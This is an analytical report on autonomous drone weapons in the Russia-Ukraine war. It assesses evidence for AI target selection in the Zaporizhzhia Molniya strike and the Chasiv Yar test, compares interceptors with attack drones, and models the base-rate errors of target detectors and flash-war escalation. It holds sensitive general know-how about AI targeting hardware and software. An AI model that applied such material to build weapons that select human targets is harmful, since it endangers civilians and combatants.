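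This drone appears to be the V2U, and journalists disagreed about what it could do. OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), an AI incident database entry, lists one article describing the V2U as selecting its own targets and another saying that drones of the time did not use AI for control.

Ukraine made a similar claim about one of its systems that month. The Kyiv Independent reported that Fedorov had announced a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 km and releases them, after which AI "independently identifies and selects targets". His examples of targets were aircraft, air-defence systems and infrastructure, all of them objects. The Institute for the Study of War thought it unclear how autonomous the system was.

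### The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, southern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that software on the drone had chosen its final target. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise the newspaper's evidence, which comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and people who examined the wreckage.

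The drone was a Molniya, a common Russian type with a range of 50 to 60 km. By this account, people chose the petrol station and programmed the route before launch. The drone flew in a group of about six and could navigate by camera. Near the station, its software was supposed to find and attack a type of object it had been trained to recognise, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded nearby without reaching its target.

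People therefore approved the attack and chose the place. Software steered the drone and was meant to detect, identify and select an object once the drone arrived. No one saw the software make that choice, so the claim that it did depends on what investigators found.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group transmitted radio signals | No pilot controlled them by radio | Whether they chose targets or flew to fixed points |
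| They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer used in robots | They could analyse video on board | What they used it for |
| The computer held images of the terrain | They could navigate by camera | Who chose the target |
| Its code listed types of target | The software could recognise and attack those types | Which object, if any, it had picked on 6 July |

The code is the most important finding because the other findings would also fit a drone that flies to a preset point and explodes. Experts could read the code only because the computer was not encrypted. The missing antennas alone would not rule out a pilot, who could have controlled the drone through a fibre-optic cable, though neither summary mentions one.

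It is less clear which drone each piece of evidence came from. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two Molniyas that had failed to detonate, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia computer in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that it made the parts, and said it does not sell them in Russia. According to Meduza, the readable computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Drones of the same type that attacked the same city probably ran similar software, so the conclusion is plausible, but it is partly inferred from other drones.

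The Insider reported that Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system killed civilians. Many journalists went further and called the drone "fully autonomous", including Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The flight was fully autonomous, but how far the choice of target was depends on what counts as the target. People chose the petrol station, and the software chose which propane tank to hit there. The people who launched the drone could not know which tank it would attack and could not stop it.

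The drone seems to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system, but only narrowly, because planners had limited the choice to one petrol station. The same software would be much more autonomous if planners set it to search a whole district for propane tanks.

The deaths also look like the result of bad steering. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the software looked for people or mistook anyone for a target. A drone that could not select targets could have failed to avoid the same building and killed the same three people. The strike is therefore evidence about attacks on objects, even though all its known victims were civilians.

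According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. The day after the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, then an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Russia had begun using AI on ordinary Molniyas "on all fronts". He said Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month but did not say how many of those had AI, though even one in a hundred would be 300 a month.

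Money is unlikely to hold Russia back. The Nvidia computer costs a few hundred dollars, and resellers stock it widely. Beskrestnov said the drones usually run YOLOv5, a freely available program that recognises and marks objects in images. He expects Russia to put the same technology on Shaheds. In August Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same model of computer in a new Russian cruise missile.

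### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The most direct claim that drones in this war have killed people autonomously comes from one source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the New Scientist report to 10 June 2026, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) attributes it to Matthew Sparkes.

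Ten small drones flew 3 to 5 km towards the front in about ten minutes. They then cut their communications and switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software searched an area for targets and attacked them. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* quotes him telling New Scientist that "whatever is found there, in this particular area, will be dead".

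If this is accurate, the drones count as autonomous weapon systems, because people chose the area and started the search, and software did everything else. This was also an anti-personnel use, though people were apparently not the only targets. The planners in Kokhanovskyy's account did not know what the drones would find, so they left far more undecided than the planners who sent the Molniya to a petrol station.

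The evidence is thin. Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), thinks it is unlikely to. Accounts of the result also differ, with one reporting two soldiers killed and another reporting several soldiers killed and a truck destroyed. The drones had cut their links, so no pilot could have watched the attacks through their cameras, and any count must come from a later check or from another drone observing the attacks.

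Kokhanovskyy also has a possible motive for telling the story. He says existing restrictions have kept the project from making progress since the test, and a company that wants those restrictions lifted would have good reason to describe what they prevent it from developing. Tom's Hardware reported that other officials at the press conference where he spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Still, his mention of the restrictions makes the claim a little more credible, because a company inventing a success to attract buyers would hardly add that it cannot sell the product.

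The restriction seems to apply only to attacks on people. Defence industry sources told New Scientist that Ukraine forbids using AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy soldiers. Mako describes the ban more broadly, as covering the final stage of any interception, but Ukraine openly uses AI to guide drones into vehicles and Shaheds. The ban's legal form is also unclear, since CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon system.

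The test may have stopped simply because drones work better with humans in the loop. One academic who commented on the New Scientist report concluded that the attack must have shown this, but the reported results do not settle it. If the drones killed two soldiers and destroyed one truck, with one drone for each, three of the ten succeeded, which is at the bottom of the 30 to 50% range that most piloted FPV units reportedly managed at the time.

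Drones may have attacked objects without human help earlier. New Scientist also referred to reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones were finding and attacking targets on their own, but only vehicles.

### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is also testing AI systems that select targets independently, according to Fedorov's remarks in the New York Times investigation. Meduza's summary gives no details of the drones or their targets, but notes that no deaths have been reported from these attacks. The tests presumably involve real targets, since Ukraine holds no part of Crimea where it could set up a practice range.

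In June 2026, Fedorov, then defence minister, said that in "the next step", "cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them", according to dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI*. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Both remarks imply that drones did not yet normally choose their own targets.

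The Crimea tests are hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official position that a human decides on every strike. The government may not regard a test as ordinary use, or it may count the decision to send a drone into an area as the human decision to strike. Under the second interpretation, the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia would also have had a human in charge.

### Hornet and Bumblebee

The Hornet mostly attacks trucks and other vehicles far behind the front. NV reporter Serhii Okunev spent several days with a crew from Omega, a Ukrainian special-forces unit, for *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (2026). The drones he describes fly automated routes past the jamming at the front and then patrol Russian supply roads. When a vehicle appears, the operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the vehicle. The drone then follows it and dives into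 it by itself, even if the driver speeds up or swerves.

*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) similarly reports that the Hornet drone's software recognises objects and shows the operator what types it has found, and the operator decides which to attack. But George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24, in an interview that Modern Ghana republished, that the Hornet can "independently select its target" and recognise a truck without any connection to its pilot. He added that the precise role of AI was unclear.

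These accounts may all be true. Software that marks trucks for an operator could also pick one to attack when the link fails, if crews let it. The many published videos of Hornet strikes cannot show whether they do. A Hornet destroys itself on impact, so footage from its own camera must have reached the crew over a working link, and someone watching could have approved the attack. A strike made without a link would leave no such video.

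A Hornet operator has little time to approve a target. The drone's cameras pick up targets at 300 to 500 m on average, and it cruises at 100 to 120 km/h. At 110 km/h it covers 400 m in 13 seconds, far less time than most air-defence crews have between the first warning and a Shahed's arrival. But an operator who hesitates can presumably turn the drone round and try again, while an air-defence crew may get only one chance.

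Shumlianskyi, who relied largely on Russian analyses, also reports that Hornets have sometimes changed targets and attacked infantry. This would matter a great deal if the software had made the change, but nothing in his account shows that it did. An operator seeing soldiers on the screen and moving the cursor would explain the change just as well.

The Hornet and the Kharkiv interceptor divide the work between human and drone in much the same way, at least while the link holds, but there are more Hornets. Omega's deputy commander for drones told NV that the Hornet is in mass production and that his unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it once made in a week, though he also credited better tactics and more experienced crews. Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026) reports that Hornets sometimes cross each other's paths.

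Less is known about the Bumblebee, another drone from the same company. According to LB.ua's summary of a March 2026 account by soldiers of Ukraine's Khartia brigade, AI helps the drone pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and carry the attack through, "with a pilot and without one", including under jamming. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone finishes an attack after losing its link, as any drone with terminal guidance does, or that it finds its own target. It is unclear from the summary which is meant, or whether the database includes people.

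### How good ordinary guidance has become

In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described a 2026 trial of guidance software from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits in three attempts.

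If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³. A drone that hits half the time therefore passes half the time. A pass rate of six in seven fits a hit rate of about 76%, although seven companies are too few to be sure. Similarly, CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised success rates from 10–20% to 70–80%.

The 500 m requirement shows clear progress, since FPV cameras reportedly could not recognise targets at that distance in May 2025. But the ministry's drones were larger than many FPV drones, and no soldiers were defending the vehicle by trying to shoot them down.

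The ministry called the final stage of the trial "fully autonomous" and said in the same announcement that a human still decides whether to strike. It also said successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but gave no starting figure and did not separate strikes on vehicles from strikes on people.

### Attack drones and interceptors compared

The table compares counter-drone use with the two kinds of ground attack on the three measures of progress: the steps software performs, the number of systems and what commanders allow.

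| | Interceptor drones | Strikes on objects | Anti-personnel use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that software has reportedly done in combat | Everything after a person picks the target and orders the attack | Picked an object at a place that people had chosen | Searched an area and attacked people |
| Use with a person picking the target | Several kills for MaXon, dozens for SkyFall | Mass use of the Hornet | No separate count |
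| Use with software picking the target | No confirmed case | Possibly hundreds a month, mostly Russian | One unconfirmed test of ten drones |
| Permission | Ukraine officially requires an operator's order | Ukraine officially requires a human decision but runs tests; Russia apparently allows it | Ukraine reportedly forbids it; Russia's rules are unclear |

Strikes on objects are ahead of counter-drone use on both measures of the technology. The only documented cases of software selecting targets in this war involve attack drones, all of them in tests or experimental models. Drones that need a person only to select the target are also used much more widely against trucks than against Shaheds.

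The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia fit the view that jamming is the main pressure towards autonomy better than the view that air defence is. They had no radio link to jam, so nobody could pick a target during the flight. Russia had to fix the target before launch or let the software choose, and it seems to have done some of each. The test near Chasiv Yar fits the jamming view less well, because those drones cut their own links.

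Anti-personnel use is ahead of interceptors only in what software has reportedly done without a human, and the evidence for that is one man's account of ten drones. There is no sign that such attacks have since become common, and the reported Ukrainian ban makes them more restricted than interceptions.

### How secrecy affects the comparison

Governments and companies publicise some of these three uses more than others. Ukraine announces new interceptors because they protect cities and attract foreign buyers. It also has good reason to publicise a Russian drone that killed civilians with nobody in control, and the evidence about Zaporizhzhia came almost entirely from Ukrainian officials. Ukraine has much less to gain from describing how its own attack drones choose their targets. Neither the Ukrainian army nor the Hornet's manufacturer answered France 24's questions about the drone. Shumlianskyi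 used existing media reports and Russian studies of the wreckage to avoid revealing anything new to Russia.

The best-documented case of machine target selection is Russian, partly by chance, because Russia had not encrypted the Molniya's software and investigators could read it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt theirs to stop Russia from copying it. Russian forces captured and dismantled a Hornet but did not get the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. The better evidence on the Russian drone therefore does not mean that Russia is ahead.

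Some of the bias is in the opposite direction. The words "AI" and "autonomous" help sell drones, and companies use them freely. NPR reported that dozens of Ukrainian units use an "autonomous" attack drone from The Fourth Law. The same company's "autonomous" Zerov-8 interceptor still needs a pilot to fly it. A count based on such labels would exaggerate autonomy in every use, including air defence.

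Attacks without a human are also the least likely to leave a record. Mako points out that a drone with no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Ukrainian units earn points for hits confirmed on video, so a crew whose drones attack out of contact would presumably earn nothing unless another drone filmed the result. The official figures therefore include many piloted attacks on soldiers but might omit autonomous ones entirely.

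For these reasons, the public record probably understates autonomy in attack drones more than in interceptors, and most of all where the targets are people. Ukraine announced the Kharkiv interceptor after only several kills, but the test Kokhanovskyy described took two years to become public. With the same delay, a similar test in summer 2026 would become public in 2028.

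## Whether counter-drone technology carries over to targeting people

SkyFall's test of its P1-SUN interceptor in a Ukrainian forest also included human targets. Team members walked around a clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers while a drone's software searched for them, according to the New York Times report that Low reproduces. The software locked on to a colleague with the call sign Forest and waited for the pilot to order a strike or call it off.

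A company building software to hit Shaheds was therefore also building software to hit soldiers. If work on interceptors makes it easier to build weapons that find people, counter-drone use also drives autonomy in anti-personnel use. This spillover could take four forms. Armies could reuse the hardware, reuse the software and its training data, carry habits from air defence into ground attack, or extend permission to attack drones without human approval to cover people as well.

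### Hardware that anyone can buy

SkyFall says its AI module runs on an ordinary processor, without an expensive graphics card (InternetUA, 2026, *Новий український дрон сам знаходить ціль*, "New Ukrainian drone finds its target by itself"). The Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia reportedly carried an off-the-shelf Nvidia computer. Parts like these work as well in a drone that attacks people as in an interceptor. But they did not originate in air defence, which probably does not account for most military purchases of them either. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds in 2024, compared with 100,000 interceptors in 2025.

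Militaries can also use whole weapons against new kinds of target. Armies turned anti-aircraft guns on ground troops in the Second World War, before such guns had software. Butterworth-Hayes lists EREN, a current munition that the Turkish company Baykar designed to attack targets in the air, on the ground and at sea. In US trials that BAE Systems reported in July 2025, a drone launched laser-guided munitions that destroyed both air and ground targets. Laser-guided munitions normally fly to a spot marked with a laser, so the trials are evidence of flexible hardware but provide little evidence about autonomy.

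There seems to be no public record of an interceptor drone or an automated anti-drone turret attacking people in combat. Interceptors would be an odd choice for this, because Ukraine already hits soldiers in very large numbers with FPV drones, which generally cost less than a P1-SUN interceptor at about $1,000. Anti-drone guns are more likely to be used against people, because the machine gun on one of Ukraine's drone-spotting ground robots can also fire at soldiers if someone aims it at them. To aim at soldiers without a human operator, the robot would need software that can recognise which people to target.

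### A drone in the sky and a fighter on the ground

Recognising a drone in flight is comparatively easy because the background is fairly plain, with few other objects in view. A Shahed also has a fixed shape and can't hide behind a wall. The software still makes mistakes. The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company behind the Zerov-8 interceptor, puts the detection accuracy of its anti-Shahed module at 80%, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones*. The module's range varies from 50 to 1,000 m with the weather.

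Yaroslav Azhniuk, who founded The Fourth Law, said the main challenge in hitting a Shahed was control and guidance, and seeing it was less of a problem (Anisimova, 2025, *Ukrainian company TFL launches mass production of FPV drone targeting system TFL-1*). The target moves fast in three dimensions, and the interceptor has to follow it through thin air and strong wind, then through the turbulence in its wake.

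This is one maker's view, but if it is right, the hardest part of building an interceptor is of little use against people. A Shahed at 185 km/h covers 51 metres a second, while a running soldier covers perhaps 6. A drone that hunts soldiers can therefore steer much less well than an interceptor, but it needs much better target recognition, which interceptor makers have had less reason to develop.

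Recognizing targets on the ground is already difficult when the target is a vehicle. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the software on its middle-strike drones distinguishes real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Russian forces have responded by painting zebra-like stripes on vehicles to confuse the software.

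A truck keeps its shape, whereas people crouch, lie down, disappear behind trees and change clothes. Soldiers on opposite sides can look much alike from above, and a civilian carrying a spade can look like a man with a rifle. Finding a human figure, as SkyFall's software did in the clearing, is therefore easier than identifying who that person is. Everyone the software detected there was a SkyFall employee playing a Russian, so the exercise, as Varenikova described it, did not test whether it could tell a Russian soldier from anyone else.

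Even a system that recognised every enemy soldier correctly couldn't reliably tell from an image whether a soldier had gained legal protection by surrendering or being wounded. Someone lying still may be wounded, hiding or taking aim. Raised hands are a clearer sign, but they may be hard to make out from behind or through branches. A human observer often has to watch what the person does next, and may know things the camera doesn't show, such as that a unit has just offered to surrender.

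### How a good detector gets most people wrong

When lawful targets are rare, most of the people a detector flags can be non-targets. In an invented example, 20 of a town's 1,000 people are lawful targets, and a detector flags 95% of them (its sensitivity) and 5% of everyone else (its false-alarm rate). It flags 19 targets and 49 other people, so 72% of its flags are wrong.

The table compares this with using the same detector to find Shaheds among 1,000 objects in the air, assuming 600 are Shaheds, in line with the upper estimate for the drones Russia launched in September 2025.

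| | Objects in the air | People in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real targets | 600 | 20 |
| Real targets flagged | 570 | 19 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 20 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 3% | 72% |

The detector has the same sensitivity, s, and false-alarm rate, f, in both columns. If b is the share of real targets, the share of wrong flags is f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb], which rises steeply as b gets small. The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2% to bring the share of wrong flags in the town down to 10%. In the air, most of the 20 mistakes would probably be decoys, which the defender may want to shoot down anyway.

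A drone that attacks everyone it flags would attack 49 people unlawfully. If the drone waits for approval, its pilot has a chance to reject those 49 flags, but would have to reject more than two out of every three flags.

The town is a harder case than much of the front line, which civilians have left. If 980 of the 1,000 people were lawful targets, the detector would flag 931 of them and only one other person by mistake. Developers who test software for use against trenches may reasonably think the 72% figure barely applies to their software.

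However, the calculation for the front line unrealistically assumes that the detector is equally unlikely to flag anyone who isn't a lawful target. Software that has learned to recognise soldiers will presumably flag a wounded soldier almost as often as a healthy one. Suppose 100 soldiers are in a trench after an assault, and 20 of them are wounded or surrendering. If the detector flags 95% of each group, it flags 76 lawful targets and 19 soldiers who aren't. A fifth of its flags are then wrong, even with no civilians nearby.

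### Videos of Shaheds do not teach software to find soldiers

SkyFall trained its software on more than 10,000 interception videos, which show aircraft against the sky and are of little help in recognising a person in a treeline. Attack drones supply far more relevant footage. Ukraine used video to confirm nearly 240,000 hits on personnel in 2025. The battlefield data that Ukraine opened to companies in March 2026 also cover ground targets, so developers do not need footage of Shaheds to start training software to find soldiers.

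Much of the other work can carry over. A program that follows a marked object from one camera frame to the next works much the same way whether the object is a drone, a truck or a person. The tools for labelling images and the methods for fitting a neural network onto a cheap chip also work much the same way, and engineers who have done this work once can do it again faster.

SkyFall's software may be an example. DroneXL (2026) noted that the pilot's screen in the forest test showed the system in "plane mode". This could mean that the program has other modes for other targets, or it could just describe how the interceptor was flying.

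### Firms that sell to both uses

The Fourth Law sells guidance for attack drones and for interceptors, and its attack product came first. In July 2025 it announced mass production of TFL-1, a module that steers an FPV drone to a target the pilot has picked. Azhniuk said then that guidance against airborne targets was achievable if someone paid for it. According to UNITED24 Media, the company's plan has five stages, starting with terminal guidance and bombing and leading to autonomous take-off, landing and swarms. The company expected these technologies to eventually make autonomous interceptors possible.

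TFL-1 already guides drones into people. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that it takes over for the last 400 to 500 m and lets drones hit personnel and equipment after terrain or jamming cuts off the pilot's control. The Kyiv Independent reported that the company's neural networks help a drone stay locked on to soldiers hiding in tree cover. Azhniuk said one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with his products, though he called the results preliminary.

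This company first built software for attack drones, largely because of jamming, and then moved into air defence, so it did not learn to target people by shooting down Shaheds. The transfer was only partial, because TFL-1 suited quadcopters and the company could not yet adapt it to fixed-wing drones. The early version of its anti-Shahed module only found and tracked the target, while the pilot flew the drone.

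Technology could also start to move the other way, from interceptors to attack drones. The Fourth Law told Militarnyi that it would add autonomous guidance and "an automatic strike-decision mechanism" to its anti-Shahed module. Militarnyi's *The Fourth Law Develops Autonomous Interceptor Drone Zerov-8* reported that the Zerov-8's full cycle of autonomous interception was in final testing. The company's TFL-1 module for attack drones leaves the choice of target to the pilot. If the new mechanism works as the company describes it, its interceptors will be more autonomous than its attack drones at this step, which matters most for targeting people, and its engineers could then transfer the mechanism to the attack drones.

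SkyFall is the better candidate for spillover from air defence. It makes both interceptors and Shrike attack drones, and the Shrikes also use AI guidance against ground targets, according to RBC-Ukraine. Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long* quotes the company as aiming for all its drones to "independently detect, identify, and engage targets". SkyFall says its first AI-assisted hits on Shaheds came in November 2025, and reporters saw it testing software on people the following June.

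That order of events is weak evidence of spillover. The reporters' visit shows that SkyFall was testing its software on people by June 2026, but the company may have started much earlier. Both products could also come from a general effort to put AI on every drone SkyFall sells, in which case neither caused the other.

A Russian manufacturer has also considered turning an attack drone into an interceptor, according to Militarnyi's *Rebels Gain Access to Secret Russian UBB-M Interceptor Project* (2026). The drone, the UBB-M, is a loitering munition, which circles until it has a target and then flies into it. Skills have also moved from attack to defence in Ukraine, where the students on the interceptor course that Bower and Martire attended had just finished FPV training.

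### Habits and permission

Air defence work could change how crews treat a machine's suggestions, even if none of its code is reused for targeting people. An operator who has approved hundreds of interceptions using software that is wrong 3% of the time has learned to approve quickly, which is reasonable at that error rate. The habit becomes dangerous if the operator moves to a unit that targets soldiers, where the software may be wrong far more often. There seems to be no documented case of this, and it would be hard to detect because hasty and careful approvals leave the same record.

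Commanders can also get used to not approving each strike. Andrii Hrytseniuk prefers supervising interceptors to approving each strike because of speed and results, and an officer in charge of attack drones could make the same argument. Gerald Mako warns in Small Wars Journal that commanders in an intense war may come to see removing humans as a practical necessity before anyone formally permits it. His warning covers military AI in general, but air defence is a likely place for the habit to start because early mistakes there do little harm.

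Mako also points out that armies approve and buy weapons as if they stayed the same for years, while a software update can greatly expand a weapon's capabilities within a week. An army might approve a gun turret for use against drones and later receive an update that enables it to recognise people. Unless the original approval names the permitted targets, the army may not need a new one.

Ukraine's reported ban on AI in the final stage of attacks on soldiers suggests that formal permission to use autonomous weapons is harder to extend from drones to people than the technology is. If years of automated air defence made governments more willing to allow automated attacks on people, Ukraine should be one of the first places where this happens.

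The accounts of TFL-1 are hard to reconcile with that ban, because a module that steers a drone into a soldier after the link fails uses AI in the final stage of an attack. The ban may apply only when software also chooses the target, or units may be ignoring it. Either way, jamming kept cutting crews off from their drones, which gave them a reason to want this guidance that did not depend on air defence.

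The law also makes it hard to extend permission for autonomous attacks on drones to attacks on people. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Sari argues that this duty applies to the specific person or object the weapon selects, so it continues until the weapon has identified that target. Sari reads the ICRC as requiring the user to complete verification before launch.

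An army can satisfy both the ICRC's reading and Sari's fairly easily with Shaheds, since every Shahed is a military object and remains one until it crashes. When the targets are people, the ICRC's reading would require the user to know before launch that anyone the weapon might select will be a lawful target when it strikes. Sari's reading would require some way of checking each person after launch. A good record against Shaheds does not help an army meet either requirement, and it would be weak evidence against the proposed bans on targeting people.

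Experience with interceptors could even make armies more cautious. If an interceptor that picked its own target brought down a friendly helicopter, commanders would probably tighten the rules for ground weapons as well.

### Drone defence that already targets people

An army can also defend itself against drones by attacking the people who fly them. Ukraine encourages this by awarding its units points for hits on Russian drone crews. Such attacks are anti-personnel use, but their purpose is to stop drones, so part of drone defence already targets people, even if no counter-drone technology carries over.

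Drone pilots are valuable targets because they are slow to replace. If a pilot flies ten drones a day and training a successor takes 110 days, about as long as it takes the Azov Corps, killing the pilot prevents up to 1,100 flights, compared with one for shooting down a drone. The real gap is smaller because armies have other pilots in reserve and in training, but the gap still explains why an army might reward its units for hitting crews.

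Interception technology is of little use for targeting drone pilots. A pilot may be in a cellar or under trees, and looks like any other soldier. An attacker has to work out whether a person is flying a drone and whether civilians are sheltering in the same building.

An autonomous weapon could target drone pilots in practice, without any software that recognises people, by homing in on their radio transmitters, as Israel's Harpy does with radars. If weapons are classified by what they aim at, this would count as a strike on an object. That would be a poor description if the army chose the transmitter because a pilot was likely to be beside it.

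Hunting drone pilots may also push attack drones toward autonomy. An army whose pilots keep getting killed can move them further from the front or give more of the flight to software. SkyFall's interceptors allow the first option, since an operator can control them from anywhere with a stable internet connection. A drone that needs no pilot after launch would leave nobody to hunt during the flight. Jamming pushes attack drones toward autonomy too, and there seem to be no figures comparing the two effects.

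### What would show that spillover had changed something

Documented technology transfers have mostly gone from attack drones to interceptors. The reported test near Chasiv Yar also took place in 2024, more than a year before SkyFall's first AI-assisted hits on Shaheds. Tom's Hardware reported that piloted drones flew over the area afterwards to check the results. If the test happened as reported, Ukrainian developers had software that could attack people before the current AI interceptors existed.

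Interceptor technology seems to have contributed little to the targeting of people so far. General-purpose parts and tracking software move between the two uses, but attack drones already had them. Changes in habits and in what is permitted could matter more, though the case for them still rests mostly on argument.

Finding the same technology in both kinds of weapon would not be enough to show that one caused the other. Better evidence would be a change in anti-personnel weapons that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the work on interceptors:

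- Investigators find code from an interceptor in a drone that selects people, especially the part that decides when to strike. Shared use of a free program such as YOLOv5 would prove little, since anyone can download it.
- Companies that make both interceptors and attack drones add automatic selection of people sooner than similar companies that make only attack drones.
- An army lets ground weapons attack people without approval and cites its record with interceptors as the reason. If it cited jamming instead, that would count for the rival view.

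The Fourth Law may provide an early test of whether autonomy spills over from air defence. If the company adds automatic strike decisions to interceptors first and to TFL-1 later, the order would finally be consistent with spillover. The evidence would be much stronger if rival firms that don't make interceptors had not added the same feature by then.

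## Whether automated defence makes escalation faster

Automated drone defence could cause many deaths without ever targeting a person, if it helped start or widen a war. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls the extreme case a "flash war". Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), he compared it to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before anyone can step in. In 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes and recovered in under an hour (Keating, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, 2026). Battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices move too quickly.

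Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries have seldom used the automatic modes of their air and missile defences in combat. He fears that this narrow area of machine control will grow over several decades, until swarms on both sides react to each other along a whole front.

### A fast shot and a fast war

Automated defence can shorten the time between detecting a target and hitting it without making escalation faster, meaning that one attack leads more quickly to further or worse attacks. For example, a ship's Phalanx gun can destroy a missile within seconds, and no further attack need follow.

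A simple model separates the speed of an exchange of attacks from whether it grows. Suppose each attack provokes an average of r further attacks by the other side. If r is 0.5, the replies die out, and one attack leads to an average total of two, including the first. If r is 2, the tenth round of replies consists of 1,024 attacks. Machines that take 10 seconds per round would reach that round in 100 seconds, while leaders who take six hours per round would need two and a half days and could call each other in the meantime. But if r is 0.5, faster machines only end the exchange sooner.

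Automating defence is therefore dangerous in Scharre's sense if it raises r, or if r is already above 1 and machines shorten the rounds. An interceptor that destroys a drone does neither by itself, because the enemy's machines will not react unless someone has programmed them to respond to the loss of a drone. Trading programs are different, because every sale moves a price that other programs monitor.

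### How an interception could spread

The argument for danger makes three claims about what happens after the first shot:

1. Machines reply before leaders can consult each other.
2. Linked systems misread each other, so that a defensive move looks like an attack.
3. The replies spread from drones to launch sites, crews and territory.

Scharre's best point in support of the first two is that soldiers can interpret broad instructions. A commander can tell them to defend themselves but not to start a war, and they will work out roughly what that means in their situation. Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

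*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes a precedent for the third claim from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a US aircraft without authorisation from Moscow. President Kennedy said that if Cuba's defenders fired on more planes, the United States should bomb the missile sites there. Such strikes would have extended the fighting from the air to the ground and presumably killed Soviet crews. No software was involved in the shootdown. Officers on the spot, like automated systems, can act before their leaders know, so automation would worsen an existing problem.

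Autonomous weapons could also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to speed. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that these weapons reduce the number of soldiers a country loses, which makes it easier for its government to win public support for war. Strong countries would then attack weak ones more readily, and rivals of similar strength would fight more small conflicts, any of which could grow. Better AI would not reduce this danger, because more capable weapons let governments risk fewer soldiers.

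This argument is mainly about weapons that replace soldiers in an attack. Interceptors mostly protect people from bombardment, so they do less to make starting a war easier. But a government that expects its defences to stop the enemy's retaliation may be more willing to strike first.

### RAND's wargame

The best-known attempt to test these ideas is a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the US research institute RAND. China faced the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. Players could set how much autonomy their systems had, and some changed it to signal resolve. RAND concluded that the systems' speed led to unintended escalation.

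The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves in the wargame. During exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, the United States and Japan switched their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous mode, while China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot the aircraft down.

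Nobody had died up to this point. The allied players then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which caused casualties and drove them out of range.

In the game, nobody reacted when the allies switched on their autonomous missile defences, and the first deaths followed a human decision. China's players may have thought it safe to attack machines, but the allies responded by killing a crew. The game is therefore much stronger evidence that retaliation spreads from machines to people than that automated defence triggers it.

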